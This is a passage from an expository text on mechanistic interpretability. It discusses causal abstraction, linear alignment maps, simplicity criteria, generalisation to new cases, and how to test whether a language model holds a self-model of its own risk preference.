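Restricting alignment maps to linear functions avoids the result of Sutter and colleagues. In the largest language model they tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task. A linear map can also miss information that is present, as linear probes did when researchers used them to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT instead of "mine" and "yours".

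Researchers face the same trade-off with probes, for which they devised control tasks. They can at least report how much accuracy a map gains as it becomes more complex. A claim about a self-model is safer if it rests on a simple map, because a complex one could produce a description of the system's habits that the system never uses. The steering vectors for risk are simple maps, but activation oracles are not.

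Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. The simplest explanation will nearly always be one without a self-model, as with tit for tat, where the one-bit version is simpler than the self-describing version. It is sensible to start by assuming that there is no self-model, but a trained network may contain more than it needs to produce its behaviour.

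Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction that requires an explanation to account for all of a network's states and justify leaving out any component. This would help rule out circuits that work alone but play no part in the whole network. It would not limit how much of the computation the map itself performs, the problem Sutter and colleagues identified later the same year.

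### Predictions about new cases

Under the theorem, a suitable map exists, but researchers may not be able to learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently captured something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order. Wu and colleagues similarly criticise an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because a direction found that way may only return one stored answer.

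This standard is more useful for language models than for XOR, which has only four pairs of inputs apart from random noise. A language model can answer endless new questions, so two explanations that agree so far may soon disagree. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have recently also called for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and evidence could refute.

Choosing new cases is harder when testing for a self-model. The usual test of causal abstraction replaces a system's internal values on one input with its values on another. If the system's strategy is fixed, its description of that strategy is the same for every input, so replacing it changes nothing. Researchers therefore can't use this test to distinguish the self-describing version of tit for tat from the one-bit version, however many games they include.

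Researchers need to test a self-description that differs between models. For example, they could train one copy of a model to seek risk and another to avoid it, then transfer the internal state that supposedly encodes the self-description from the cautious copy to the risk-seeking one. If that state is a self-model that guides both choices and reports, the risk-seeking copy should become more cautious in new kinds of decision and describe itself as more cautious, while its answers about other people should stay the same. A map that had only memorised the training questions would be unlikely to produce all these results.

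### Behaviour and mechanism together

These tests use behaviour to judge claims about internal states. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this is unavoidable and that treating behavioural and mechanistic research as alternatives is misleading. Researchers need behaviour to identify what requires explanation, and they judge most interventions by how the output changes. Unusual errors can also suggest which mechanism to look for. The taxi network's failures on detours, for instance, gave Beckmann and colleagues something to explain.

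Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists can explain a process by the firing of neurons, and explain that firing by the channels that let ions through a cell's membrane. Both accounts can be true, and which is more useful depends on what the researcher wants to predict or change. Similarly, a researcher can say that the Sokoban agent prefers short routes, or that short paths in its activations connect first and suppress longer ones.

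This reply works when the explanations are at different levels. It is weaker against the findings of Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. It also does not show that an agent has a self-model, because a description of an agent can be useful without being stored in the agent.

A more helpful distinction, which Williams and colleagues take from the philosophy of mind, is between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries the information, and its content, what the information is about. Many of the rival explanations of XOR differ only about the vehicle, such as which neuron stands for "at least one". A claim that a model represents its own liking for risk doesn't depend on which neurons are involved, but it fails if the content might just as well be risk in general. Asking a steered model about other people's preferences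 therefore tests the claim more directly than locating the vector more precisely would.
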